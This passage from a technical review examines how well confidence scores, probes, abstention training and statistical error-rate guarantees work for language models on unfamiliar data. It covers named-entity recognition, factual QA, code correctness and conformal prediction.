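Comparing right with wrong examples removes most of the disadvantage of distance scores, which strongly supports the idea behind the method. But neither new score by itself beats MaxProb. The best combination gains 0.3 points on both familiar reviews and the mixture, so the improvement seems to have little to do with distribution shift.

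The shift was also mild. The published scores imply an error rate of about 26.5% on familiar reviews and 28% on the mixture. In Kamath and colleagues' study, the error rate was more than three times as high outside SQuAD as on it. When a model is almost as accurate on unfamiliar text as on familiar text, there is little room for MaxProb to rank the two groups wrongly.

Gains on images were much larger. With CLIP, a model that matches images to text, the best combination lowered average AURC from 8.43 to 5.01. However, most of this improvement came from replacing MaxProb with the gap between the two highest raw scores, which alone lowered it to 5.67. On the reviews, that gap did slightly worse than MaxProb.

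The method needs one pass over labelled training data to store the vectors, then a distance calculation for each new input. It also needs enough wrong predictions on the training data to describe them, and a fine-tuned model may make few.

### A different temperature for each input

Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, builds distance into the softmax itself. The new function replaces the constant e with a base that depends on the input:

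p(k) = (2 + q)^(d × z(k)) / Σ (2 + q)^(d × z(j)), with the sum running over all labels j.

The value q is the number of training examples, counted outward from the one nearest the input, before the first that the model got wrong or whose label differs from the current prediction. To find d, one computes, for each class, the share of held-out examples that are farther from their nearest training example than the input is from its own. The smallest of these shares is d, which falls from 1 to 0 as the input moves away from the training data.

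Suppose two labels have scores of 2 and 0. An ordinary softmax gives the top label a probability of 0.88. With q = 50 and d = 1, the new function gives it more than 0.999. Lowering d to 0.1 reduces this to 0.69, and at d = 0 both labels get 0.5.

The formula equals a softmax with a temperature of 1 / (d × ln(2 + q)), so each input has its own temperature.

Schmaltz tested the function on two frozen language models, Phi-3.5 with 3.8 billion parameters and Mixtral with 47 billion. A small added network learned to classify film reviews as positive or negative from the models' hidden states. The tests included 4,750 social media posts. The full method answers only if q and the new probability both pass thresholds fitted to held-out film reviews. The other methods in the table answer when their top probability is at least 0.95. The table's figures are for Phi-3.5.

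| Method | Reviews: coverage | Reviews: accuracy | Posts: coverage | Posts: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb, original model | 98% | 93% | 96% | 78% |
| MaxProb, added network | 84% | 99% | about 9% | 85% |
| Bayesian output layer | 82% | 99% | about 7% | 94% |
| Similarity-distance-magnitude | 68% | 99% | under 2% | 100% |

The method stayed accurate under a shift where MaxProb failed, but by abstaining on almost every post (with Mixtral, it answered around 2% of the posts and got about 95% of those right). On the familiar reviews, the share it answered was 16 percentage points lower than with MaxProb on a comparable added network, at the same accuracy.

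These results compare methods at fixed thresholds, so they don't show which one ranks inputs best. A stricter threshold would also raise MaxProb's accuracy. The original Phi-3.5 model was right on 99% of the posts it confidently labelled positive, and those made up a quarter of all posts. Nearly all its errors were on posts it labelled negative. The same imbalance appeared on the film reviews, where its confident positive predictions were 98% accurate and its negative ones 88%. A calibrator with the predicted label as a feature could have used this imbalance, as Varshney and colleagues' calibrator did on DNLI.

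In a test on 245 true-or-false statements written by a language model, the method answered 12% with Phi-3.5 and got them all right. With Mixtral, it found no suitable threshold for 95% accuracy, so it refused every statement. Schmaltz treats such a refusal as a useful warning that the model or data is too weak for the target. The method requires training the added network and searching the training set for every new input, so a deployed system must keep that set available.

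### Training a model to doubt unfamiliar text

Rudner, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning with Uncertainty-Aware Priors Makes Vision and Language Foundation Models More Reliable*, change fine-tuning instead. In Bayesian statistics, a prior states which parameter values are plausible before one sees the data, and training balances it against the fit to the labels:

log p(parameters | data) = log p(labels | inputs, parameters) + log p(parameters) + constant.

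Rudner and colleagues use a prior that favours parameters that make the model uncertain on inputs meaningfully different from the training data, whereas a common prior favours small parameters, whatever predictions they produce. Two parameter settings that fit the training labels equally well may differ greatly on other text, and this prior favours the one that is less confident there. The exact calculation is intractable, so they use a variational approximation, which replaces the true distribution over parameters with a simpler one.

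They report significantly better calibration, selective prediction and detection of semantic shift on image and text classification. Under semantic shift, inputs come from classes absent from the training data, so the base model cannot get them right and caution is always correct. *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Deterioration Risk Prediction with Multimodal Data* (Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout, 2026) applies the same approach to predicting which patients will deteriorate.

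The burden is mainly on the developer, who needs access to the model's parameters, a modified training procedure and a way to represent unfamiliar inputs.

Under covariate shift, such a prior may have the same weakness as outlier detection. Lowering a SQuAD model's confidence equally on all TriviaQA questions would help separate them from SQuAD questions, but it wouldn't help separate right TriviaQA answers from wrong ones.

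## Do these methods work for fine-tuned generative models?

BERT and RoBERTa choose from a fixed set of answers, either a few labels or the spans of a passage. A generative model such as Qwen or Llama writes its answer one token at a time and could in principle write anything. MaxProb has no exact counterpart for generative models, because there are too many possible answers to list them all and compare their probabilities.

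### What changes when the model writes its answer

The probability of a written answer y is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the input and the tokens before it:

p(y | x) = p(1) × p(2) × … × p(n).

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as answers get longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 3-token answer gets 0.73 and a 20-token answer gets 0.12.

The same answer can also have many correct wordings. Suppose the right year is 1911, and a model gives "1911" a probability of 0.40, "in 1911" 0.35 and "1987" 0.25. The right year has a total probability of 0.75, but the most likely wording has a probability of only 0.40.

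Several confidence scores address these problems. Length-normalised sequence probability replaces the product with a geometric mean:

C(seq) = exp((1/n) Σ log p(i)), with the sum running over all n tokens.

It equals 0.9 for both the short and the long answer above. Answer-span probability is the same mean, taken over only the tokens that make up the answer, such as a name or a year. It requires locating the answer in the output, which is easy when the output has a fixed format.

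Self-consistency samples K more outputs and takes the share that contain the same answer as the original. If the original answer is 1911 and four of five samples also give 1911, the score is 0.8. A related measure, semantic entropy, groups the samples by meaning and computes −Σ q(g) log q(g), where q(g) is the share of probability in group g. It is zero when all the samples agree and 0.50 for a split of 0.8 and 0.2.

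P(True) comes from a second prompt, which contains the question and the proposed answer and asks whether the answer is correct. It compares the model's scores for the tokens "True" and "False":

P(True) = 1 / (1 + exp(z(False) − z(True))).

Scores of 2 for "True" and 1 for "False" give "True" a probability of 0.73. Finally, a hidden-state probe is a learned calibrator whose features are the model's hidden states. The simplest version is a logistic regression trained on answers marked right or wrong.

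Sequence and span probability are by-products of writing the answer, so they need no extra run of the model. P(True) needs one extra run, and self-consistency with five samples means writing six outputs instead of one. A probe adds almost no computation but needs labelled answers.

Only part of the evidence on these scores comes from models fine-tuned for the task being tested. Most of the rest comes from general instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow many kinds of requests. Moving such a model from one question set to another is a distribution shift mainly for the error detector, because the language model itself was never trained on a narrow dataset.

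### Names in filings, news and tweets

The closest parallel to the BERT studies is *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, in which Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned models to find the names of people, organisations and places in sentences. They trained the models on about 1,000 sentences from US company filings, then tested them on about 300 each from filings, financial news and general-topic tweets.

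They compared a BERT model, which labels each token, with two Qwen2.5 models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters), which write a list of names and types. They fine-tuned the Qwen models with LoRA, which keeps the original parameters frozen and trains only small corrections to them. BERT's F1 fell from 70.3 on filings to 38.3 on news and 24.1 on tweets. The smaller Qwen model scored much lower than BERT on filings (37.4) but slightly higher on tweets (26.7).

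The table shows AUROC for telling right names from wrong ones, averaged over three training runs.

| Model and score | Filings | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MaxProb | 0.922 | 0.633 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 0.5B, sequence probability | 0.839 | 0.661 | 0.626 |
| Qwen 0.5B, span probability | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.721 |
| Qwen 0.5B, probability of the type | 0.492 | 0.536 | 0.511 |
| Qwen 0.5B, self-consistency | 0.690 | 0.671 | 0.682 |

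The score that does best on filings falls by 0.21 on tweets, where it is among the worst. Span probability falls by only 0.08. Self-consistency hardly changes, though it starts much lower. Its values are much better calibrated than the others, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10 to 0.12, compared with 0.36 to 0.41 for span probability.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the output format inflates sequence probability. To label a single name, Qwen has to write something like {"entities": [{"text": "Apple", "type": "ORG"}]}. Once it has learned this format, it gives the brackets, quotation marks and field names probabilities near 1 on any input. Suppose an output has 18 such tokens at 0.999 and a two-token name. Lowering the probability of each name token from 0.9 to 0.5 only reduces sequence probability from 0.99 to 0.93. On tweets, average sequence probability stayed above 0.9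 even for wrong predictions.

This explains the high values better than the poor ranking. If every output had the same mix of format and name tokens, sequence and span probability would rank the outputs in nearly the same order. The mix varies, though, and that changes the order. For example, in a 60-token output whose other tokens all have probability 0.999, the same doubtful name would give a sequence probability of 0.98 instead of 0.93.

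Another possible cause is that sequence probability gives every name in a sentence the same score, so it cannot distinguish a correct name from an incorrect one in the same sentence. This matters most on tweets, where the published precision and recall imply about 1.6 predicted names per tweet, compared with 0.8 per sentence in filings and 0.6 in news. The advantage of span probability is also much larger on tweets than on news. Zheng and colleagues did not test their explanation. Averaging the span probabilities within each sentence would help to separate the two causes, because it would exclude the format tokens but still give every name in the sentence the same score.

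The advantage may not hold in larger models either. In the only training run of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, AUROC on tweets was 0.637 for sequence probability and 0.638 for span probability.

### When almost every output contains an error

A system that extracts names may need every name in a sentence to be right, so Zheng and colleagues gave each sentence the confidence of its least certain name. On filings, 34.3% of the smaller Qwen model's outputs contained an error, but among the 40% with the highest span confidence, fewer than 2% did. On news, abstaining on most sentences lowered the error rate from 58.8% to between 15% and 25%.

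On tweets, about 95% of outputs contained an error, and none of the scores separated out a useful set of error-free outputs. At that rate, only about 50 of 1,000 tweets would have error-free outputs, so even with a perfect ranking, the model could answer only about 6% of the tweets at 80% accuracy. A good but imperfect threshold might accept half of the error-free outputs and a tenth of the others. That would be 25 error-free outputs and 95 with errors, an error rate of 79%.

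The scores still gave some indication of which names were correct. Keeping only the 60% of names with the highest span probability raised the share of correct names from 30.8% to 42.7%. That could help someone reviewing the list, but 42.7% is far too low for automatic use.

Agreement between samples can be misleading. Qwen often mislabelled prominent capitalised words as names in all five samples, so these errors got a perfect self-consistency score. Span probability was better at catching invented names, which do not occur in the sentence. On tweets, 67% of these were in the lowest third by confidence. However, a simple text search would catch all invented names without a confidence score.

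Zheng and colleagues recommend sending strongly unfamiliar text directly to a person, but they did not build a detector for it. Such a filter is wasteful when a model still answers many unfamiliar questions correctly, as the SQuAD model does, but it is much easier to justify when only 5% of outputs are usable.

### Choosing which answers to show

Terven and colleagues studied factual questions that Qwen3-14B answers without a passage. They used the general instruction-tuned model to answer and trained only the error detector for the task. Their simple filter turns P(True) into a probability using two parameters fitted on 500 TriviaQA questions. Their learned selector is built like a learned calibrator, except that its classifier is Qwen3-14B with a LoRA adapter, trained on 8,000 of the model's own answers.

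With their utility score at threshold τ (1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one, 0 for abstaining), an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p × (1 − τ) − (1 − p) × τ = p − τ,

so answering pays only when p is above τ. At τ = 0.85, one error cancels the gain from almost six right answers. Over a whole test set, the score is positive only if the error rate among the answers is below 1 − τ.

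The table gives averages over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, except for the error rates, which are calculated from the pooled answers at both thresholds. NQ-Open consists of questions from Natural Questions without their passages.

| Method | TriviaQA: coverage | TriviaQA: errors | TriviaQA: utility | NQ-Open: coverage | NQ-Open: errors | NQ-Open: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
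| P(True), unadjusted | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 | 50.7% | 70.4% | −0.229 |
| P(True), adjusted | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Best reinforcement learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answers more questions than the P(True) filter and makes fewer errors, but the two improvements come largely from different thresholds. At a threshold of 0.65, the selector lowers the error rate from 23.0% to 16.2% and raises coverage only from 40% to about 41%. Most of the rise in average coverage comes from the 0.85 threshold, where the filter answers only two of 2,000 questions, while the selector answers 20.9% with an error rate of 11.3%.

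The extra labels alone do not explain the gain. When Terven and colleagues refitted P(True) on the selector's 8,000 labelled answers, its utility stayed at 0.024. This two-parameter adjustment can change the values of P(True) but cannot add information about the question or answer. The selector can add such information, and its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.852, compared with 0.779 for P(True).

On NQ-Open, the selector also ranks answers better than P(True), with an AUROC of 0.787 against 0.648. But its utility is below zero, the score for never answering. At a threshold of 0.65, the error rate was 45.7%, and it had to be below 35% for the utility to be positive. At 0.85, it was 33.8% and had to be below 15%. Strict grading accounts for some of these errors, but the selector's probabilities, which were adjusted on TriviaQA, were also too high for the new questions.

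### Reinforcement learning as the alternative

Instead of adding a selector, a developer can train the model itself to write "I don't know". Terven and colleagues sampled eight responses to each training question, scored them with the rule above, and made responses more likely if they scored better than the others. They tried four variants with three random seeds each.

None of the variants gave a consistent gain. In one comparison, basing the reward on the threshold stated in the prompt instead of a fixed 0.75 raised utility by 0.051 and 0.075 with two seeds and lowered it by 0.019 with the third.

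The reward may be part of the difficulty. At τ = 0.65, a right answer scores 0.35 and a wrong one −0.65. At τ = 0.85, the scores are 0.15 and −0.85. The difference is 1 in both cases, so the threshold affects what the model learns only when some of the eight responses abstain.

These results don't show that selection is better than reinforcement learning in general, because the selector used 2,000 questions and each reinforcement learning run used 504. However, each reinforcement learning run took about two hours, while the selector took about 40 minutes, not counting the time to generate its training answers.

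Other researchers have had more success. A method called TruthRL gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, examined where its gains come from. They compared it with selection at equal coverage, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. At coverage c, the selective risk splits exactly into three terms:

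risk = r(0)/c − G(answer) − ((1 − c)/c) × G(withhold).

Here r(0) is the starting model's error rate when it answers every question. G(answer) is the number of wrong answers that training corrects minus the number of right answers it makes wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. G(withhold) is the share of withheld questions that the starting model would have got wrong.

Suppose the starting model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, the system answers 60 of them, correcting eight wrong answers and making two right ones wrong. Of the 40 questions it doesn't answer, the starting model got 28 wrong. G(answer) is 6/60 = 0.10 and G(withhold) is 28/40 = 0.70, so the risk is 0.667 − 0.10 − 0.467 = 0.10. A selector that withheld equally well but changed no answers would have a risk of 0.20.

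In the actual tests, G(withhold) averaged 84.3% for TruthRL. Selection on the starting model reached only 59.5% with the average log probability of the tokens, but 84.6% with semantic entropy. TruthRL still looked better at abstaining, but its remaining advantage came entirely from better answers. G(answer) was positive in all nine combinations of model and dataset and averaged 5.1%.

If so, training for accuracy alone and then adding a selector should work about as well. Zhang and colleagues also tested this. The table gives the average risk at the coverage that resulted from TruthRL.

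| Method | Average risk |
|---|---|
| Starting model, selection by semantic entropy | 31.3% |
| Starting model, selection by hidden-state probe | 31.5% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% |
| Accuracy training, then semantic entropy | 27.4% |
| Accuracy training, then hidden-state probe | 26.0% |

Accuracy training with a probe had an average risk 1.5 points lower than TruthRL across three settings of TruthRL's reward for abstaining, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The whole advantage came from Qwen3-8B, which reasons in writing before it answers. The risk was 5.1 points lower on that model but 0.3 points higher on the two instruction-tuned models, which is close to a tie.

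The clearer benefit of a separate selector is that a developer can adjust how cautious the model is at any time by moving the selector's threshold. Changing the reward for abstaining in TruthRL was not an effective way to do this, since its three versions differed in coverage by less than 5 points in eight of the nine settings.

### What accuracy training does to confidence

Training a model for accuracy often makes its own confidence signals less reliable. Zhang and colleagues found that it raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every test, but several confidence scores became substantially worse at ranking Llama-3.1-8B's answers by likely correctness. A probe refitted to the trained model did much better.

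Luo and colleagues found a similar problem under distribution shift. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on either HotpotQA or a collection of mathematics problems to answer questions and state its confidence as a number. They tried the usual reward for accuracy, one that also penalizes poor calibration, and one based on AURC. The AURC reward depends on how a response ranks by confidence among the N responses in a batch. Its size is N times the amount that an error at that rank would add to AURC, and it is positive if the response is right and negative if it is wrong. In a batch of 1,536 responses, the most confident one gains or loses 7.9 and the least confident one 0.0007. The table shows the resulting AURC, where lower is better.

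| Trained on | Tested on | No extra training | Accuracy reward | Calibration reward | AURC reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | In-domain | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| | OOD | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Mathematics | In-domain | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| | OOD | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

In both cases, the accuracy reward improved AURC in-domain and worsened it out of domain. The model trained with this reward on HotpotQA stated almost the same confidence whether its answers were right or wrong. Its average stated confidence was 1.00 on HotpotQA questions that all three trained models got right and 0.98 on those that all three got wrong. With the AURC reward, the averages were 0.89 and 0.52.

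The AURC reward was best in every row, but its out-of-domain advantage seems fragile. When Luo and colleagues cut the number of responses ranked together from 1,536 to 1,024 or 512, AURC after HotpotQA training stayed at 0.44 or 0.45 in-domain but rose to 0.47 or 0.48 out of domain, which is worse than with no extra training.

### Do correctness probes transfer between datasets?

A probe is trained on labelled answers, so its usefulness on unfamiliar data depends on how well it transfers from its training data. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which probes trained on one dataset did much worse on others. This is likely because a probe can learn a shortcut, such as using an answer's length to predict errors if long answers in its training data are more often wrong.

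They tried to remove such shortcuts by appending the word "True" or "False" to each answer and training the probe to predict whether that word was accurate. Every answer, right or wrong, is equally likely to appear with either word, so its length or style alone does not predict the label.

They trained small neural networks on the hidden states of three general instruction-tuned models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, using only TriviaQA. The table compares the networks' AUROC with that of ordinary right-or-wrong probes.

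| Model | Test dataset | True/False probe | Ordinary probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | TriviaQA | 0.759 | 0.769 |
| | HaluEval | 0.745 | 0.654 |
| | PopQA | 0.653 | 0.541 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.752 |
| | HaluEval | 0.710 | 0.694 |
| | PopQA | 0.678 | 0.642 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | TriviaQA | 0.732 | 0.615 |
| | HaluEval | 0.678 | 0.607 |
| | PopQA | 0.573 | 0.585 |

The True/False probe did better than the ordinary probe in five of the six tests on new datasets, although the ordinary probe did better on TriviaQA for two of the three models. So some information about correctness transfers, but with an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.75, many errors still can't be separated from correct answers.

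The new labels may not be the cause, because the two probes also read hidden states at different positions, one at the added word and the other at the end of the answer. A neural network could also still use the shortcut by combining it with the added word. For example, if long answers are usually wrong, it could learn that "False" is usually accurate when added to a long answer. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Their main comparisons are between kinds of probe, so they don't show whether any probe beats the model's own probability.

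A probe can perform well on familiar data but transfer poorly. After Gemma's hidden states were compressed from 2,304 numbers to 64, a retrained probe kept 85% of the original probe's above-chance AUROC on TriviaQA and 95% on HaluEval, but only 56% on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. With 16 numbers, it did no better than chance on PopQA.

### Beating the top probability on familiar questions

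On multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to write a letter, researchers can compare probes directly with MaxProb. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog et al., 2026) does this for nine general instruction-tuned models of 3 to 72 billion parameters on five datasets. Its probe uses features of the path through the layers rather than one layer's hidden state. Certain blocks in each layer add a vector, or step, to the hidden state, and the features measure how large these steps are, how sharply they turn and how directly they lead to the endpoint.

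For example, one feature divides the distance from start to finish by the total length of the steps. Two equal steps in the same direction give 1, two at right angles give 0.71, and two in opposite directions give 0. The probe combines such features with MaxProb.

It had a lower AURC than MaxProb in 41 of 45 combinations of model and dataset. The gains were largest where MaxProb did worst. On a test of faulty summaries, AURC for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 42.2 to 21.1 on a scale of 0 to 100. On MMLU, AURC for Qwen2.5-14B fell only from 11.1 to 10.9.

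The probes beat MaxProb unusually consistently, but each was trained on thousands of labelled questions from the same dataset it was tested on. When Eusebi and colleagues left one dataset out of training and tested on it, the probe beat MaxProb only in some cases. The signs of an error also differed between datasets. On the summaries, errors often came with a large, late change of direction, while on a reading-comprehension dataset they came with a sideways drift in the middle layers.

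A probe can also do well without adding much to signals that are easier to obtain. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) first built a strong detector without hidden states, using the prompt, the text and format of the answer, token probabilities and agreement between samples. They then added a hidden-state probe and measured the change in AUROC.

Two general instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, were tested on two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the models wrote the catalogue numbers of known attack techniques and software weaknesses, and a number that does not exist counted as an error. The other was a multiple-choice test.

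| Task | Model | Without hidden states | Hidden states only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue numbers | Qwen | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| | Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 |
| | Llama | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 |

Used alone, the probe performs best on the catalogue numbers, but it adds at most 0.004 there. A better way of extracting the hidden states raised Qwen's gain only from 0.002 to 0.004. This task leaves little room for improvement, partly because the same invented numbers can occur in both the training and test data. A detector given only the numbers already reached 0.983 for Qwen.

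The gain on multiple choice is larger, but its size depends on what the baseline includes. Llama often explained its choice, and the gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039 once the baseline included the full explanation. All these tests used familiar data, so they don't show whether hidden states add more or less under distribution shift.

### Which signals of code correctness survive

Computer code is a clean test because programs can be checked by running them against test cases, which largely avoids the problem of different wordings. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two open-weight models, the programming model Qwen3-Coder-30B and the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b, write programs and then judge each one with a single "Yes" or "No". The researchers predicted both whether the program was correct and whether the model's verdict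 on it was correct. These differ when a model rejects a faulty program, because the verdict is then correct even though the program is not.

They trained detectors on one programming language and tested them on another, using Python, C++ and Java. They also tested how well detectors transferred between LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithm puzzles, and BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that use software libraries.

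One of their probes uses only six directions in the hidden state. They found these directions by copying part of the hidden state from the model's run on one program into its run on another, and searching for the part that transferred the verdict. They hope that directions that control the verdict will be more stable than ones that merely correlate with errors. The table shows AUROC for Qwen3-Coder.

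| Target | Score | Same language | New language | Puzzles to practical tasks | Practical tasks to puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Output probability | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.552 | 0.669 |
| | Full hidden-state probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.480 | 0.516 |
| | Six-direction probe | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.695 |
| Program | Output probability | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.650 | 0.815 |
| | Full hidden-state probe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.656 | 0.697 |
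| | Six-direction probe | 0.861 | 0.810 | 0.642 | 0.815 |

The full probe far outperforms the output probability in the language it was trained on, but loses most of that advantage in a new language. The six-direction probe keeps more of the advantage when predicting verdicts. For each pair of languages, it beat the best method that does not use these directions, by an average of 0.042 (margin of error 0.021). Random sets of six directions did no better than the full hidden state, so the improvement does not come simply from using fewer directions.

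This advantage did not extend to program correctness or to gpt-oss. When the detectors were moved from puzzles to practical tasks, both probes predicted Qwen3-Coder's verdicts slightly worse than chance, and output probability did better than both. Output probability is therefore the safer choice when the kind of task may change, though it is a weak signal.

Predictions of program correctness transferred better between benchmarks, but largely because the detectors identified hard problems. Suppose a model writes ten programs for each of two problems, and nine pass on the first problem but only one passes on the second. If a detector gives every program for the first problem the same high score and every program for the second the same low score, its AUROC is 0.90, even though its scores don't separate correct from incorrect programs for the same problem.

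Campos and colleagues therefore also calculated AUROC within each problem. In a new language, it was 0.58 to 0.64 for program correctness, compared with 0.67 to 0.81 over all programs together. Such a detector can help a developer decide which problems need more testing, but is little help in choosing among programs for the same problem.

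## Can a target error rate be promised on unfamiliar data?

A confidence score only ranks a system's answers. To deploy the system, a developer must also choose a threshold, often to meet a limit such as "no more than 5% of answers wrong". A statistical guarantee can support such a limit if later inputs resemble the calibration data (labelled examples set aside for choosing the threshold). On unfamiliar data, the guarantee requires new labels or extra assumptions.

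### From an observed error rate to a promised one

Suppose a developer has 500 calibration examples, and at some threshold the system answers 300 of them and gets 15 wrong. The observed selective risk is 5%, but the true rate may be higher because 300 answers are a small sample. Geifman and El-Yaniv use an exact binomial bound. They find the error rate b at which 15 or fewer errors in 300 answers would occur with only a small probability δ:

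Σ C(300, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(300 − j) = δ, with the sum running over j from 0 to 15.

For δ = 0.05, b is about 7.6%, so the developer can promise an error rate of at most 7.6% with 95% confidence, but not 5%. A promise of 5% would require the system to make at most eight errors in the 300 answers. Even a system that makes no errors needs 59 answered examples to support that promise.

This calculation holds for one threshold chosen in advance. A developer who picks the best of many thresholds is more likely to get one that passed by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore limit the number of attempts. Their procedure sorts the m calibration examples by confidence and runs a binary search of ⌈log₂ m⌉ steps, lowering the threshold if the bound is below the target and raising it otherwise. With 500 examples there are nine steps, and each uses δ/9 instead of δ. The bound for 15 errors in 300 answers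 then rises from 7.6% to about 9.1%.

A test of the procedure on CIFAR-10 used about 5,000 labelled images to set the threshold. With a target error rate of 1% and δ = 0.001, the system answered 79% of a separate test set and got 0.92% of those answers wrong.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ among the thresholds. It tests them in a fixed order, from strict to lenient, and stops at the first one that fails. It can return a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the target only if the first such threshold in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

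*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) applied binomial bounds to seven general instruction-tuned models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. It used semantic entropy over ten samples as the confidence score and 100 random splits of each dataset into calibration and test halves. With a 10% target on TriviaQA, selective risk averaged 8.6% to 9.2%, depending on the model, and coverage ranged from 52% to almost 100%.

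The choice of bound made a large difference at a 5% target. Hoeffding's simpler bound adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the observed error rate, where n is the number of answers. For 15 errors in 300 answers, it gives 12.1%, compared with 7.6% from the exact bound. On TriviaQA, Hoeffding's bound never produced a valid threshold for six of the seven models, while the exact bound nearly always failed for only one.

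Dong and Shinnou divide δ by the number of thresholds in their proof but use δ undivided in their experiments. They justify this by citing fixed-sequence testing, yet their published algorithm tries every threshold and returns the most lenient one that passes. Their reported results therefore come from a less cautious procedure than the one they proved valid.

Even a valid procedure can miss the target on average in the cases where it finds a threshold. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, the procedure found a threshold for Vicuna-13B at a 5% target in only 14 of the 100 splits, and selective risk in those 14 averaged 5.5%. The guarantee limits how often a developer ends up with a bad threshold across all attempts, including those that find none. When few attempts find a threshold, most of those thresholds may have been found by luck.

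### Errors per question and errors per answer

For a multiple-choice question, conformal prediction instead returns a set of options that should contain the right one with probability 1 − α. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) describes the standard version. Each calibration example gets a score, here one minus the probability of the right option. With m calibration examples, the threshold is the ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉th lowest score, which is the 451st when m = 500 and α = 0.1. For a new question, the set contains every option whose score is at or below the threshold. A system can then answer when the set has exactly one option and abstain otherwise.

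Conformal abstention can also control wrong answers directly. The developer lowers the confidence threshold for as long as

(number of wrong answers given + 1) / (number of calibration examples + 1) ≤ α.

With 500 examples and α = 0.1, this allows up to 49 wrong answers. On average, at most 10% of all new questions will then receive a wrong answer.

This guarantee limits errors per question, whereas selective risk counts errors per answer. If the system answers 40% of questions and gets a quarter of those wrong, 10% of all questions receive a wrong answer. This satisfies a limit of α = 10%, but a user who receives an answer faces a 25% chance of error. In general, selective risk can be as high as α divided by coverage.

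Errors per question are easier to control than selective risk because lowering the threshold can only add wrong answers. Selective risk can rise and fall as the threshold is lowered, as it did in the earlier example with ten predictions.

### When the data or the model changes

All these guarantees assume that calibration examples and later inputs come from the same distribution. The binomial bound applies only to the error rate on that distribution, and the rate may differ on another. In the earlier example with 200 questions, a threshold that gives 95% accuracy on in-domain questions gives 87% on the mixture.

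The promised error rate may also not hold when the questions stay the same but the model's settings change. Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters under 12 combinations of three levels of numerical precision and four softmax temperatures. Developers often lower the precision to save memory. The target was for 90% of the sets of answers to contain the right one.

On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, 90.2% of the sets did so when calibration and deployment both used 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. The average fell to 63.9% when the threshold was calibrated under one of the other 11 configurations, and the worst configuration averaged 50.8%. On CommonsenseQA, the corresponding figures were 91.2%, 82.7% and 78.9%.

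To see how temperature can do this, suppose three options have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the third is right. Its probability is 0.19 at T = 2 but only 0.016 at T = 0.5. A threshold that admits every option with a probability of at least 0.1 would therefore include the right option at T = 2 and exclude it at T = 0.5. A threshold on MaxProb has the same weakness, because the same change in temperature raises the top probability from 0.51 to 0.87.

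Using the most cautious of the 12 thresholds restored the 90% rate in nearly all cases, but it produced larger sets, so it would leave fewer questions with a single option. A developer who controls the settings can do better by rerunning the same labelled examples after every change. This is not possible with new data, because the developer has no labels for it.

### Why unlabelled text is not enough

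A developer can often collect plenty of unlabelled text from a new domain, but that text doesn't determine the right answers. Two domains can contain the same inputs and have different right answers, for example if one group of users wants to know whether one sentence entails another and a second group wants to know whether the two are strict paraphrases.

The text and the model's outputs are identical in both cases, so any method that uses only these must choose the same threshold in both. If the selective risk at that threshold is 5% in one case and 50% in the other, the method can't guarantee a risk below 50% across both cases.

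If we assume covariate shift, this example cannot arise, because the right answer to each input stays the same. But the new domain may still contain more of the inputs that the model gets wrong. If the model errs on 10% of familiar questions, and the questions it gets wrong are twice as common in the new domain, its error rate doubles to 20%. The developer can detect this from unlabelled questions only by recognising the kinds of question that cause errors, and text varies in too many ways to check them all.

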